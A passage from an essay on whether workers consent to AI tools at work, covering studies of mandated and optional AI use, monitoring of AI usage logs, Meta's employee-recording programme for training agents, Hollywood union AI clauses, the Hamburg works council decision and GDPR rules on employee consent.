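Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, offers one explanation. *Conceptualising Reflective Use* (2026) summarises its central claim, that people regulate their own actions better when they have autonomy, competence and relatedness, meaning connection with others. Autonomy here means endorsing what one does, whether or not one chose it. A surgeon who has to complete a safety checklist can do so autonomously if she sees the point of it. If an employer imposes a tool without giving a reason that staff accept, the theory predicts that they will do what the employer measures, explore little, and stop when the employer stops checking.

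Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?* describes a study by Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford University, Roshni Raveendhran and Tami Kim, who began by interviewing 184 employees at a law firm, an advertising agency and an IT services company. Employees who had to use AI felt that it had stripped their work of meaning, and they lost interest in learning new skills. One expected anything learned today to be out of date within a month. That worry is as much about how fast AI changes as about being required to use it, so the employee might also have had it about a tool they had chosen.

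The researchers then spent nearly two years observing two divisions of the law firm that were alike in size, type of work and pay, and had the same AI tool for drafting contracts. In one division, the manager presented the tool to the paralegals as a way to work faster. They used it only for their existing tasks and reported feeling like cogs in a machine. In the other, the manager asked the paralegals which tasks bored them and what they had always wanted time for. These paralegals used the tool 58 per cent more and experimented with it 70 per cent more. They tried it on legal research and asked to attend strategy meetings with the lawyers.

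Those figures compare two ways of introducing a tool, neither of which left people alone with it. The second division also got formal training, weekly lunches for sharing tips, help with harder work, and time set aside for trying things out. Any of these, or a better manager, might explain its results. Karunakaran told Canadian HR Reporter's *Want staff to embrace AI at work?* (2026) that when other divisions copied the message, use rose and then declined because those divisions still judged paralegals mostly by how many cases they got through. Self-determination theory can explain this decline, but so can self-interest, since a paralegal whose rating depends on her caseload has little to gain from an afternoon of legal research.

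People who accept AI can also find it a strain. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026) reports interviews with 21 people at a large Danish software company that was promoting AI heavily. They showed little opposition to the technology, but they worried about being accountable for code they had not written, enjoyed their work less, and felt they were losing their craft. Pressure made this worse, for instance when the company asked people to rate their own use against an "AI maturity model". Removing that pressure would have relieved only part of the strain.

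A quota for AI use can also override workers' sensible habits about when to use it. Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed thirteen interns and junior developers in Brazil, where some teams set deadlines that assume the use of AI. The interviewees most often decided whether to use it by asking if they could check the result. One used it only for things she already knew how to do, because otherwise she could not tell whether its answers were right. If she had to meet a monthly quota, she might run out of such tasks and start using AI for work she could not check.

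### Experiments on imposed and chosen AI

Many experiments assign people to use AI, but few include a group that can choose whether to use it, so the results usually cannot separate the effect of the tool from the effect of having no choice. Fortune (2025) describes experiments with 3,500 people in which participants who used ChatGPT for one task and then did another without it reported an 11 per cent fall in intrinsic motivation and a 20 per cent rise in boredom. Penn State describes an experiment in which researchers told some people to work actively with AI and others to copy and paste its answers, and those who copied found the work less meaningful. Both groups were following instructions, so that difference came from how they used AI.

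*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, 2026) comes closer to testing what happens when someone else makes the decision. Chi assigned 470 people either to write their own goals or to receive goals that a language model had written from their reflections. The model's goals scored much higher on a standard checklist for good goals, but people felt that these goals were less their own. Two weeks later, 46.6 per cent of those given the model's goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 72.8 per cent of those who wrote their own. An employer who has AI draft his staff's annual objectives might therefore get better-written objectives but less effort towards meeting them. The result is less relevant to tasks that don't require personal commitment, such as filling in addresses.

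Having a choice does not always protect people from bad advice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked participants about obscure details in films, using questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment without money at stake, people with no AI declined 32 per cent of the time, and people who could ask it for advice declined 2 per cent. In another, where the advice appeared whether people wanted it or not, the figures were 35 per cent without AI and 1 per cent with it. Choice made little difference because people who could ask for advice did so on more than five questions out of six.

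Imposed AI may even lead to better decisions. *Give Me a Choice* (2024) discusses an experiment by de Vreede and colleagues in which people who always had AI support felt less autonomous but performed better than people who could choose whether to see it. The paper attributes the better performance to other features of the experiment, not to the loss of autonomy, which is plausible because people who always see good advice will probably follow it more often.

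Workers can also suffer from AI that nobody made them use. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye spent eight months in 2025 observing a 200-person American technology company. According to Winsome Marketing, the company offered subscriptions to AI tools but did not require employees to use them. Employees worked faster, took over other people's tasks, and let their work spread into evenings and weekends, though Thomson Reuters notes that nobody had asked them to.

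### What a short mandate can teach

One experiment compared staff who had to use an AI tool with staff who were free to choose, and its results favour a mandate. Xinyu Cao, Jiankun Sun and two colleagues worked with an online education company in China whose AI tool matched prospective students with teachers for a trial class. CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?* reports that sales staff used the tool for only about 20 per cent of prospective students, mostly those who seemed unlikely to sign up. The researchers divided 171 salespeople into three groups for three weeks. One group had to use the tool, another could not use it, and the third could choose.

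The tool won about as many customers as the staff did by hand, with much less work. When everyone could choose again after the three weeks, staff who had been required to use the tool used it almost 16 per cent more than the control group. Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*, Sun's account of the experiment, adds that this difference did not fade and held for both heavy and light previous users. The staff who had been under the mandate also became more willing to use the tool for promising students.

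The mandate seems to have worked by correcting workers' mistaken view of the tool, which came from selection bias in their own experience. If 30 per cent of promising students and 10 per cent of unpromising ones sign up, whether the salesperson or the tool picks the teacher, a salesperson who uses the tool only for unpromising students will see it succeed a third as often as she does. She will conclude that it is bad, keep it away from promising students, and never find out that she is wrong. Once she has to use it for everyone, she can make a fair comparison. Habit alone does not explain the result, because the salespeople whose sales improved most during the mandate used the tool most afterwards.

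This counts against the prediction that people drop an imposed tool as soon as they can. A defender of self-determination theory could say that the tool made the salespeople feel competent, which outweighed their loss of autonomy. That may be true, but employers can get little guidance from a theory that fits both outcomes until someone measures how much each need matters. The harm may also take longer to appear. The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026), reports that Karunakaran and his colleagues found that mandates may raise productivity at first but leave employees feeling devalued later. The salespeople used a simple tool to pick teachers for three weeks, which is a mild imposition compared with a permanent quota, and the tool did not replace the part of the job they were proudest of.

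Mandates can have other benefits. An employer who requires a tool has a strong reason to train everyone, including employees who would never have asked for a course. A mandate may also remove the embarrassment of using AI. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants expected a researcher to review their use of AI. They followed its recommendations less and got fewer answers right, although their pay depended only on their performance. If everyone has to use a tool, using it no longer suggests that someone could not manage without it. Employers could get some of the same effect by using the tool openly themselves.

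### Whether later approval justifies earlier compulsion

Suppose one of these salespeople objected to the mandate in its first week but is glad of it a month later. Her approval is good evidence that the tool suits her, but approving of the mandate later does not mean she consented to it. This is the natural counterpart of Manson's claim that later regret does not cancel consent. Similarly, if a man takes his neighbour's car without asking and returns it with a full tank, he still took it without permission, even if she thanks him.

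Compulsion can sometimes be justified without consent. In *Paternalism* (1972), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin compares a parent's restrictions to a bet that the child will later see that they were wise. He is much stricter about restricting adults for their own good, which requires showing that the benefit is real and using a less restrictive method if one would work. By that standard, the education company should first have shown its staff a fair comparison of their results with the tool's. If they did not believe the figures, a three-week trial would be easier to defend. On the contract view, the company needs no such defence, because it has the authority, as an employer, to choose how to match students with teachers.

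Workers' approval of a required AI tool is weaker evidence in its favour if the requirement produced that approval. A translator who has spent three years correcting machine output may say she could not go back to working without it, and she may be right, because she can no longer translate as well unaided. Workers who hated the tool may also have quit before anyone asked their opinion. If 30 employees start under a mandate, six quit over it, and 20 of the remaining 24 approve a year later, a survey will show 83 per cent approval, although only two-thirds of those who faced the mandate are known to approve.

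The salespeople's approval is more convincing because they could stop using the tool after three weeks, and many carried on. The medical-device company kept its quota in force, so it could not tell which employees valued the assistant and which were using it to avoid a fine. It could have required everyone to try the assistant for a month, with training and no minimum number of queries, and then let them decide whether to keep using it.

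Better still, the employer could have asked its staff first. Odysseus, another of Dworkin's examples, told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged for release. In the same way, staff who suspect they are prejudiced against a tool could vote for a compulsory trial with a fixed end. An employee who votes for the trial agrees in advance to be overruled if she complains in the second week, but one who votes against it does not. If the tool hasn't helped an employee who voted against the trial by the time it ends, her employer should let her go back to working without it.

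## Whether choosing a tool protects a worker from monitoring

A worker who is free to stop using an AI tool may still leave a record of everything she did with it. Suppose she chooses to use her company's optional assistant for her own convenience. The assistant logs every query, and she does not know who reads the log. If her manager does, he can use the tool to monitor how she works.

### From a question to a performance review

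Suppose she signs in with her company account and asks the assistant to explain a tax rule. The software stores her name, the time and the text of her question. At the end of the month, a dashboard counts her queries, sorts them by topic and compares her with her team. Her manager sees that she made 140 queries when the average was 60, and that 30 of hers were about basic tax rules. At her annual review, he asks whether she knows enough to do her job. She had been writing a guide for a new colleague, but the dashboard does not show that.

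The worker chose only to ask the assistant questions. Her employer decided to keep them under her name, and her manager decided to raise them at her review. The assistant would have been just as useful to her if the company had deleted the text after a week, shown managers only team totals, or kept usage figures out of reviews.

If a worker asks a colleague about a tax rule, her manager will probably never know. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, observes that AI recommendations leave a "durable and auditable trace", whereas it is hard to tell later whose advice someone followed in a meeting. Asking a chatbot instead therefore makes the worker easier to monitor, even if her employer has no plans to monitor her.

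A worker who pays for her own chatbot does not appear on her employer's dashboard. But she bears the cost, and the chatbot company now holds her questions on terms her employer could not negotiate. If she pastes in a client's file and it leaks, she may be held responsible. Her privacy also depends on whose computer she uses, because screenshot software on a work laptop captures a private account as easily as a company one. Such software is easy to get. In Scientific American, Michele Molè, who studies employment law at the University of Groningen, compares adding a monitoring app to downloading Spotify.

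### Permission to use, to observe and to train

A worker who agrees to use an AI assistant has not agreed to let her manager read what she types into it. Even if she agrees to both, she has not agreed to let the company use that record to train an AI system that might later do her job. A designer might be glad to use an image generator and not mind her manager seeing how often she uses it, but refuse to let the company train a model on her sketches. Her colleague might happily contribute his sketches to the model if nobody could trace them to him, but object to a manager monitoring his work.

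In April 2026 Meta announced that it would install software on its American employees' work computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. The company wanted to teach AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, how people use things like dropdown menus. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a memo telling staff they could help just by doing their daily work. A Meta spokesperson said the company would not use the data for performance reviews, according to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*. Meta therefore separated training from observation by managers, but it did not ask employees to agree to either.

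Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes another memo, in which Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, described a future where agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them. Some staff feared that they were training their replacements. They had reason to worry, since by June Meta had cut about 8,000 jobs that year, roughly a tenth of its workforce.

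Bosworth had told employees that they could not opt out on a work laptop. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes* reports that this changed in June, after more than 1,500 people signed a petition. Staff could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. They could also request a full exemption, though the memo announcing the change did not say who would qualify. A pause helps someone who has to open an immigration document, but it does little for someone who objects to training the agents at all.

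Then a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could access the recorded data, including private conversations, and Meta halted the programme. In mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that the programme was suspended, not cancelled, and that participation would be optional if it returned. Meta had not explained whether it ever trained a model on the recordings. The discovery weakens the assurance about performance reviews, because a manager who can open a recording may be influenced by it whatever the official policy is.

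Optional participation would give employees a good deal of control over their privacy but very little over their jobs. An agent trained on recordings of 20,000 people will work almost as well if one of them withdraws. Those who agree may also help automate the jobs of those who refuse. Collective bargaining is therefore a better way to decide whether recordings can be used to train agents than individual consent. A union could ask for a share of the savings or a promise of no layoffs, but one employee has little to bargain with if the company can do without her recordings.

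A defender of the contract view can reply that employers have always learned from their staff. An experienced clerk who writes a manual may make herself easier to replace, and few people think her employer needs special permission to ask for one. But the clerk knows she is writing a manual and can ask for something in return. Meta's software recorded small habits that employees had probably never thought of as something they were selling, and most of the employees had agreed to their salaries before either side knew those habits were worth recording.

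Someone may also agree to supply training data that is not entirely hers to give. Roytburg mentions a report that OpenAI, through the data firm Handshake AI, asked contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs after removing anything confidential. The contractors could presumably decline, but their former employers and any colleagues who had worked on the same files had no say.

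### How being watched changes the use of AI

A worker who has agreed to let her employer see her AI use may benefit less from the tool as a result. In July 2025 Almog hired 450 American freelancers on the job platform Upwork to sort 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and clock. Each worker picked a category, saw a recommendation from an AI she knew was right 85 per cent of the time, and could keep her answer or switch to the AI's. The job paid $10, and about 30 per cent of workers would be offered a second job at $20. A high score from a human resources specialist improved a worker's chances of getting that offer.

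Almog randomly divided the workers into three groups. For the first group, the specialist would see only the share of final answers that were right. For the second, the specialist would also see how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. For the third, the specialist would see both measures, but the workers were told that the specialist already knew about their strong records on the platform. All the workers knew that the specialist had instructions to look for accuracy in the same task, with the same AI.

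Workers switched to the AI's answer on 30.5 per cent of pictures when their use of it was private. When the specialist could see that use, they switched on 26.2 per cent, and their final accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent. They also spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers got no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Reassuring them about their records made no difference.

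Almog explains the loss with a simple model. Let p be the chance that a worker's own answer is right and κ the chance that the AI's is. To be as accurate as possible, she should switch whenever p is below κ. If she expects the specialist to mark her down for relying on AI, she switches only when

p < κ − λ,

where λ is the penalty she expects, measured in accuracy. With κ at 85 per cent and λ at 10 points, a worker who is 80 per cent sure keeps her own answer, although the AI's is more likely to be right. If the specialist rewards AI use instead, λ is negative and she accepts advice that is worse than her own judgement. A boss who likes to see AI in the log could therefore lower accuracy too.

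The workers seem to have expected the specialist to judge as they would have. Almog later asked some of them to rate other workers' records, with a bonus that depended only on accuracy. On average, they deducted slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer. Embarrassment may matter as well as money. In the earlier experiment in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, people who expected a researcher to go over their AI use on a video call were 55 per cent more likely to feel uncomfortable about the call.

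The participants did half-hour jobs for strangers, and a manager who has known someone for years may read the same figures more kindly. But Almog thinks the effect could be larger in ordinary workplaces, because few managers promise to ignore everything except accuracy. The participants didn't have to follow the AI, yet they used it less well because someone would see what they chose. An employer who logs the use of an optional tool may therefore make it less useful to the people who wanted it.

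### Monitoring that workers never chose

The call-centre worker cannot decline the software that scores her, and software of this kind is common. OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90 per cent said their firm had at least one of fifteen kinds of software for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers, compared with an average of 79 per cent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan. The definition includes programs that only draw up shifts, and not all of this software uses AI. Still, more than three-quarters of the American managers said their firm had at least ten of the fifteen kinds.

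Sixty per cent of managers thought the software improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds of those who used it had at least one worry. The most common were that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision (28 per cent) and that they could not follow the software's logic (27 per cent), so the call-centre worker's manager may not know what her score measures any more than she does.

Workers may not have had a say even when their firm says it consulted them. Almost two-thirds of firms said they had consulted workers, but *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, notes that these firms mainly consulted managers.

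Studies find that electronic monitoring, on average, raises workers' stress without changing their performance. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues found that workers had better attitudes where monitoring was more open and less invasive. Monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance. Employers therefore have good reason to explain what they record, though a worker can still find monitoring a strain when she knows exactly why it is done.

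Individual studies reach different results. *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025) followed 223 employees in China and found that those under more monitoring performed better, whether its aim was to develop their skills or to prevent misconduct. Employees' confidence in their own abilities explained part of the link. Better-run firms may monitor more, so the study does not show that monitoring improved performance, but it does suggest that some systems are more useful than the average, and others may be worse. LPE Project's *Your Boss is Probably Spying on You* reports that American workers under more intensive productivity monitoring have more anxiety, unsafe working speeds and serious injuries, although dangerous jobs may attract more monitoring.

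### Whether putting up with an AI manager shows consent

*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) gives employers a reason to doubt that workers who carry on cheerfully under an AI manager accept it. In the experiment, 382 players each had three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe in a workplace built inside the video game Minecraft. After each attempt, a manager rated the player as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the player got nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents accordingly. Some players had a human manager, some had a human who saw an AI's recommendation, and the rest had one of two AI managers.

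Human managers paid an average of 29 cents an attempt. An AI that followed rules about how quickly players progressed paid 18 cents, about 40 per cent less, but its workers felt no less fairly treated and stayed about as motivated. The other AI, which had learned from people's ratings of recorded games, paid 11 cents, and its workers felt less motivated and less fairly treated.

Dong and colleagues think people take a low rating less personally when it comes from a machine. Players felt unfairly treated when human managers rated them lower than they had rated themselves. When the rule-based AI did so, it affected players' sense of fairness much less. But many players under the AI had little reason that they knew of to complain, because it rated 88 per cent of attempts as intermediate and 61 per cent of all players had described themselves that way. Human managers rated 46 per cent of attempts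 as advanced, so some players under the AI probably lost 30 cents an attempt without realising it.

Their acquiescence is therefore weak evidence of consent. They had agreed to take part in a study, but they could not talk to each other and had no obvious way to learn that others earned more for similar work, so they may not have known there was a pay gap to object to. The experiment lasted about 40 minutes, and most players were young men. Real colleagues would probably compare their pay over several months. An employer who wants to know whether staff accept an AI manager should first tell them how the ratings and pay it gives differ from a human manager's.

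### What employers' reasons justify

Employers often have good reasons to keep some record of AI use, such as controlling costs, protecting clients' secrets, tracing security breaches and keeping people safe. But each reason justifies collecting only certain information and showing it only to certain people.

| Reason | What the employer needs | What it does not justify |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Total use by team | Reading anyone's questions |
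| Client confidentiality | Software that blocks client files, and alerts to a security officer | Showing a manager all the other queries |
| Security | Names and times, locked away unless there is a breach | Using the log in performance reviews |
| Safety | A named record of serious events | Ranking staff by speed |

Safety can be the strongest reason for monitoring a named person. If a nurse overrides a warning about a fatal overdose, the hospital has to know who did it and why, and she could not reasonably expect to opt out. The hospital would need a separate reason to count the questions she asks its chatbot.

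Monitoring workers for security creates a security risk of its own, because the records can leak. Meta's recordings became a privacy problem in this way. *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026) found that all nine of the widely used platforms it examined passed identifying data about workers to third parties. An employer who buys such a platform to prevent leaks should check where the platform sends the company's data.

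Employers often monitor workers to raise productivity, but this is a weak reason if performance does not improve on average. Monitoring for productivity can also lead managers to measure the wrong thing. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes a pharmacist whose managers recorded how many appointments she held and how long they lasted, then told her to make them shorter. She often worked through interpreters with patients who spoke limited English. These appointments presumably took longer, and the extra time may have been worthwhile.

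An employer's reasons for monitoring do not always persuade people. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* cites research in which the usual justifications did not make a heavily monitored company seem any more ethical. The justifications may still be right, since people can misjudge a safety measure. But an employer cannot assume that workers have accepted monitoring just because they have read the policy.

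### When everyone else opts in

Even when each worker can opt out of monitoring, her privacy also depends on what her colleagues do. Suppose five workers' AI logs would score 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 out of 10, and their manager sees only the logs they agree to share. If nobody shares, he assumes that each worker's score is the average, 6, so the top two gain by sharing. The average of the remaining three is then 4, so the worker with 6 shares as well. That leaves an average of 3, so the worker with 4 shares too. All four shared freely, but the fifth now can't hide that she scored worst, even if she opts out. Economists call this *unravelling*.

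Privacy rarely unravels so completely in real offices, because people also refuse on principle. How much a refusal reveals depends on how many good workers refuse. In an office of 100, suppose ten people do very little and all ten keep their logs private. If 40 of the other 90 do the same, a fifth of the people with private logs are idle. If only five of the others do, two-thirds are. A conscientious worker who values her privacy therefore looks more suspicious as her colleagues share their logs, though she has done nothing differently. If all the other freelancers in Almog's experiment had shown their AI use, one who hid hers might have fared no better than if she had shown it.

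An employer can also punish refusal directly. Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026) describes a New Jersey lawsuit by a former employee of Sutherland Healthcare Solutions. She alleges that the company fired her after she objected to software that photographed her through her webcam about 160 times a day. Her doctor had cited anxiety and lupus flare-ups. If her account is right, she could keep her job only by accepting the software, so it would be wrong to say that colleagues who accepted it agreed freely.

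Almog's experiment happened to include one way to stop clients from drawing conclusions about workers who refuse to disclose how much they rely on AI. Almog had planned to state in workers' Upwork feedback whether they relied on AI more or less than average. A university ethics committee worried that this might harm the workers, so Almog asked them whether they wanted the information included and promised to leave it out for everyone if even one person objected. About 30 per cent objected, so nobody's feedback contained it and future clients could not tell who had refused.

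Giving each worker a veto over monitoring the team protects people who object, but it overrules the rest, some of whom may want to show how well they use AI. It would also block most monitoring. If each worker has a 30 per cent chance of objecting, the chance that nobody on a team of ten objects is only about 3 per cent. An employer with a weak reason for monitoring could reasonably accept this, but a hospital tracking fatal overdoses could not.

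A less drastic method is to keep managers from seeing who has opted out. The IT department could remove those workers' logs and give each manager only a team total, without saying how many people it covers. A manager could not tell who was missing from a large team's total but could probably guess in a team of three, where the company would do better to withhold the figures.

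## How contracts and laws have used the distinction

A right to decline an AI tool does little for workers if their employer can punish them for declining. Some people think a rule against such punishment is enough, because each worker can then choose whether to use the tool. Others doubt that a worker on her own will risk annoying her manager, and point out that she cannot decline software that covers the whole workplace. They want to require union or works council approval for such tools, or to ban the worst ones by law even if workers have signed contracts accepting them.

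### The screenwriters' right to refuse

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of American film and television writers, won a right to refuse AI after a strike in 2023. At first the studios offered only annual meetings about technology, according to the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*. They eventually accepted a clause, described in *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023), under which a writer may use AI in her writing if the company consents and she follows its policies, but the company cannot require her to use it.

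The clause protects a writer's right to refuse AI much more than her right to use it, which depends on the company's permission. The company has a fair reason to want this control, because AI-written material may weaken its copyright in the script. But the clause doesn't help a dyslexic writer whose studio forbids her to use a chatbot. In LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*, John Rogers, a member of the guild's board, described the clause as "us being open to the future", though he added that every writer he knew loathed AI. If he was right about his colleagues, few writers in 2023 minded needing permission.

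On its own, the right to refuse would have been easy to get around. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) explains that writers feared studios would generate a first draft with AI and hire a person only to revise it. Revision pays much less than original work. Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for an original script and $40,000 for a rewrite. It could save $60,000 by giving a writer an AI draft, without ever asking her to use AI herself. The agreement removes this saving by treating her as the script's first writer, so she earns the full fee. The studio must also tell her if any material it gives her came from AI.

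According to the WGA's summary of its 2026 agreement, which runs until 1 May 2030, all these protections continue. Under the new agreement, a studio that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must also notify the guild in writing, and the guild can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. This term gives neither the guild nor the writer a veto. Collective bargaining over training makes sense here, as it does with Meta's recordings of its staff, but a right to a discussion gives the guild little power. The guild also reserves the right to argue that its contract or the law already prohibits such training.

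### Hiring and competition

Screenwriters move from job to job, so a studio that cannot order a writer to use AI may hire someone who will. None of the AI rules listed in the Writers Guild of America West's guide for members deals with this. Suppose a producer is choosing between two equally good writers, Sara, who works unaided and needs six weeks for a draft, and Paul, who uses AI with the studio's consent and needs three. Hiring Paul requires nothing of Sara, but if other producers do the same for a year, she may have to start using AI to stay in the profession. On Olsaretti's account, she would then be using it non-voluntarily, even though no studio had broken the rule against requiring it.

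The guild's minimum rates reduce this competition. Unlike Ines, the translator who cut her rate to win work, Paul cannot sell a script for less than the minimum. But a studio that hires him still gets its draft sooner, and he might write twice as many scripts, leaving fewer for Sara.

The guild also advises writers to refuse if a company asks to transcribe a pitch meeting with AI, because the transcript would amount to free written material. A famous writer can easily follow this advice, but a newcomer would have to say no to the person deciding whether to hire her. She might be better off if the contract stopped companies from asking.

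### Actors and directors

A studio can copy an actor's face and voice and then use the copy without her. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, therefore had to bargain over uses of AI that an actor might never see. Its members ratified a four-year agreement in 2026 with 91.4 per cent in favour, according to Screen Daily.

Some terms of the 2026 tentative agreement for television and film actors rely on each actor's consent. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) explains that producers could previously use a digital replica to dub an actor into another language without asking her. They will need her consent for productions that start filming in July 2027 or later. A producer who wants to scan an actor must also have a business reason and be able to state it. He need not volunteer the reason, so she should ask for it in order to weigh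 it.

Other terms restrict the use of replicas even with consent. If an actor could refuse to work during a strike, producers may not use her replica in her place where that use requires consent. Without this rule, studios could film through the strike using replicas that actors had agreed to months earlier. Producers also may not use a child's replica to show the child nude or in a simulated sex scene.

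Individual consent cannot protect actors from a *synthetic*, a computer-generated performer who does not resemble any identifiable actor. The producer has nobody to ask for consent, and the actor who would have got the part may never find out, so the union bargains over synthetics instead. A producer must notify the union and show that the synthetic adds "significant additional value" compared with both a human actor and a replica of one. If they cannot agree, the union can ask an arbitrator for damages, which may exceed what an actor would have earned. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the contract does not define "significant additional value". The union expects the process to take about a month, and that delay may deter producers as much as the damages do.

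TheWrap also reports that people expected the union to demand a payment into a fund for each synthetic, equal to the wage of the actor it replaced. Studio sources called this a nonstarter. The payment would have resembled the tax on automated tasks that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend, but at a much higher rate, since it would have left producers no saving on pay.

The directors' union, the DGA (2026), renewed a rule that a person must do its members' work. Its new agreement also gives directors control over AI-generated footage and makes employers pay for a programme to improve directors' skills. Control of the footage is worth more to a director than a right to refuse to use AI herself, because it lets her shape how a film uses AI. But she also decides for other people, such as an editor who has to work with the footage, and the directors' contract gives the editor no say.

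In *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, which compares the three agreements, the law firm Jackson Lewis expects unions to keep seeking such terms. Most workers, such as typists in non-union offices, would find these terms hard to copy because they lack the power of Hollywood's unions, which cover much of their industry and can stop production.

### The Hamburg decision

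German law gives many employees collective power even if they could not organise a strike. Their works council has a right of *co-determination* on some matters, so the employer may not act on them until the council agrees or a conciliation board settles the dispute. On 16 January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court decided whether this right applied to a chatbot that staff were free to ignore (case 24 BVGa 1/24).

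A medical technology manufacturer encouraged its staff to use ChatGPT and similar tools, but did not require it. Fingerle and Schubert (2024), two German lawyers, explain that anyone who wanted to use them had to open a private account and pay for it. The company published guidelines on its intranet, but did not know who had an account or what they typed. The works council asked it to block the tools and remove the guidelines until the two sides agreed on rules. When the company refused, the council applied for an injunction.

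The council argued that the guidelines regulated employees' conduct. Works councils have co-determination rights over workplace conduct, such as dress codes, but not over how employees carry out their tasks. The court held that ChatGPT was a work tool and that the guidelines only concerned how people did their work. The council also cited its right to a say in health protection, but the court rejected this argument because the council had not identified any specific danger.

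The main dispute was about monitoring, because a works council has co-determination over technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The court accepted that ChatGPT's maker might record what people typed, but this employer could not see those records and so could not use them to put pressure on anyone. Employees also had to label work that AI had helped them with. As the law blog Employment Law Worldview explains, the court did not count this as monitoring by equipment, because the employees did the labelling themselves.

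The employer might still have learned something from the staff's browser histories. But the council had already used its right there by reaching an agreement with the company about browsers, as SHRM's account of the case notes. Each employee could therefore decide alone whether to use ChatGPT, while a collective agreement governed the records this left on the company's computers. The court added that employers must inform and consult the council before they introduce AI. The council can then object, but it cannot block the decision.

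The court's reasons depended less on individual choice than on who could see the data. If rules about using ChatGPT concern only how people work, an order to use it would seem to as well. But the council could have a veto over even an optional tool if the tool records what each person does. Fingerle and Schubert think a court would have to judge company accounts differently, and compare them to Microsoft's Office 365. *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, from another law firm, CMS, gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot writing the minutes of a meeting, which would show who had said what. The worker with the optional tool could therefore have her works council's protection while the subscriber did not, although both are free to refuse.

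This is a sensible way to protect workers from surveillance, but it gives employers an incentive to make staff buy their own accounts and accept the AI provider's terms, since that avoids negotiations. The University of Hamburg found a better way in April 2024, when it opened a system based on ChatGPT to all its staff. Everyone used one central account, and the university said it stored neither log-ins nor queries. It did not involve the staff council because, it said, the system could not monitor anyone. Employees got a free tool that did not monitor them, but they had no formal say over other matters, such as whether managers would expect more work from people who had it.

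The Hamburg decision has limited weight as a precedent. A court of first instance made it in urgent proceedings, and Germany's Federal Labour Court had earlier taken a broader view, under which equipment counted as designed for monitoring if it could be used for monitoring, whether or not the employer itself had access to the data. A higher court could therefore reach a different result even for private accounts. Covington's *German co-determination framework for employers (As of July 2026)* (2026) advises companies to check early whether an AI system requires the council's involvement. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), from the German union federation DGB, calls for new and clear rules on co-determination.

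### Why European regulators doubt employees' consent

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a legal basis for processing data about staff. Consent is one such basis, but employees must give it freely and be able to refuse or withdraw it without suffering for it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, doubts that most employees can do this. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the Board explains that employees depend on their employer and may fear the consequences of refusing, even if nobody has threatened them. For example, an employee is unlikely to be able to respond freely if her employer asks for her consent to switch on cameras where she works.

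The board's reasoning resembles Olsaretti's, but it looks at the relationship between employer and employee rather than each employee's circumstances. Marta, who has savings and two job offers, could probably consent freely to having her screen recorded, but Lin, whose visa depends on her job, could not. A rule that treated them differently would require their employer to look into their bank balances and their children's health, a worse intrusion than many the rule was meant to prevent. Distrusting consent from both is simpler, but it gives Marta's real agreement too little weight.

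The guidelines allow exceptions. In one example, a film crew wants to shoot in part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there if they agree to appear in the background. Those who decline get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building during filming. Since no one loses anything by refusing, those who agree can do so freely. An optional AI assistant could meet the same standard if people who declined it had an equally good way to do their work and their managers did not hold the refusal against them.

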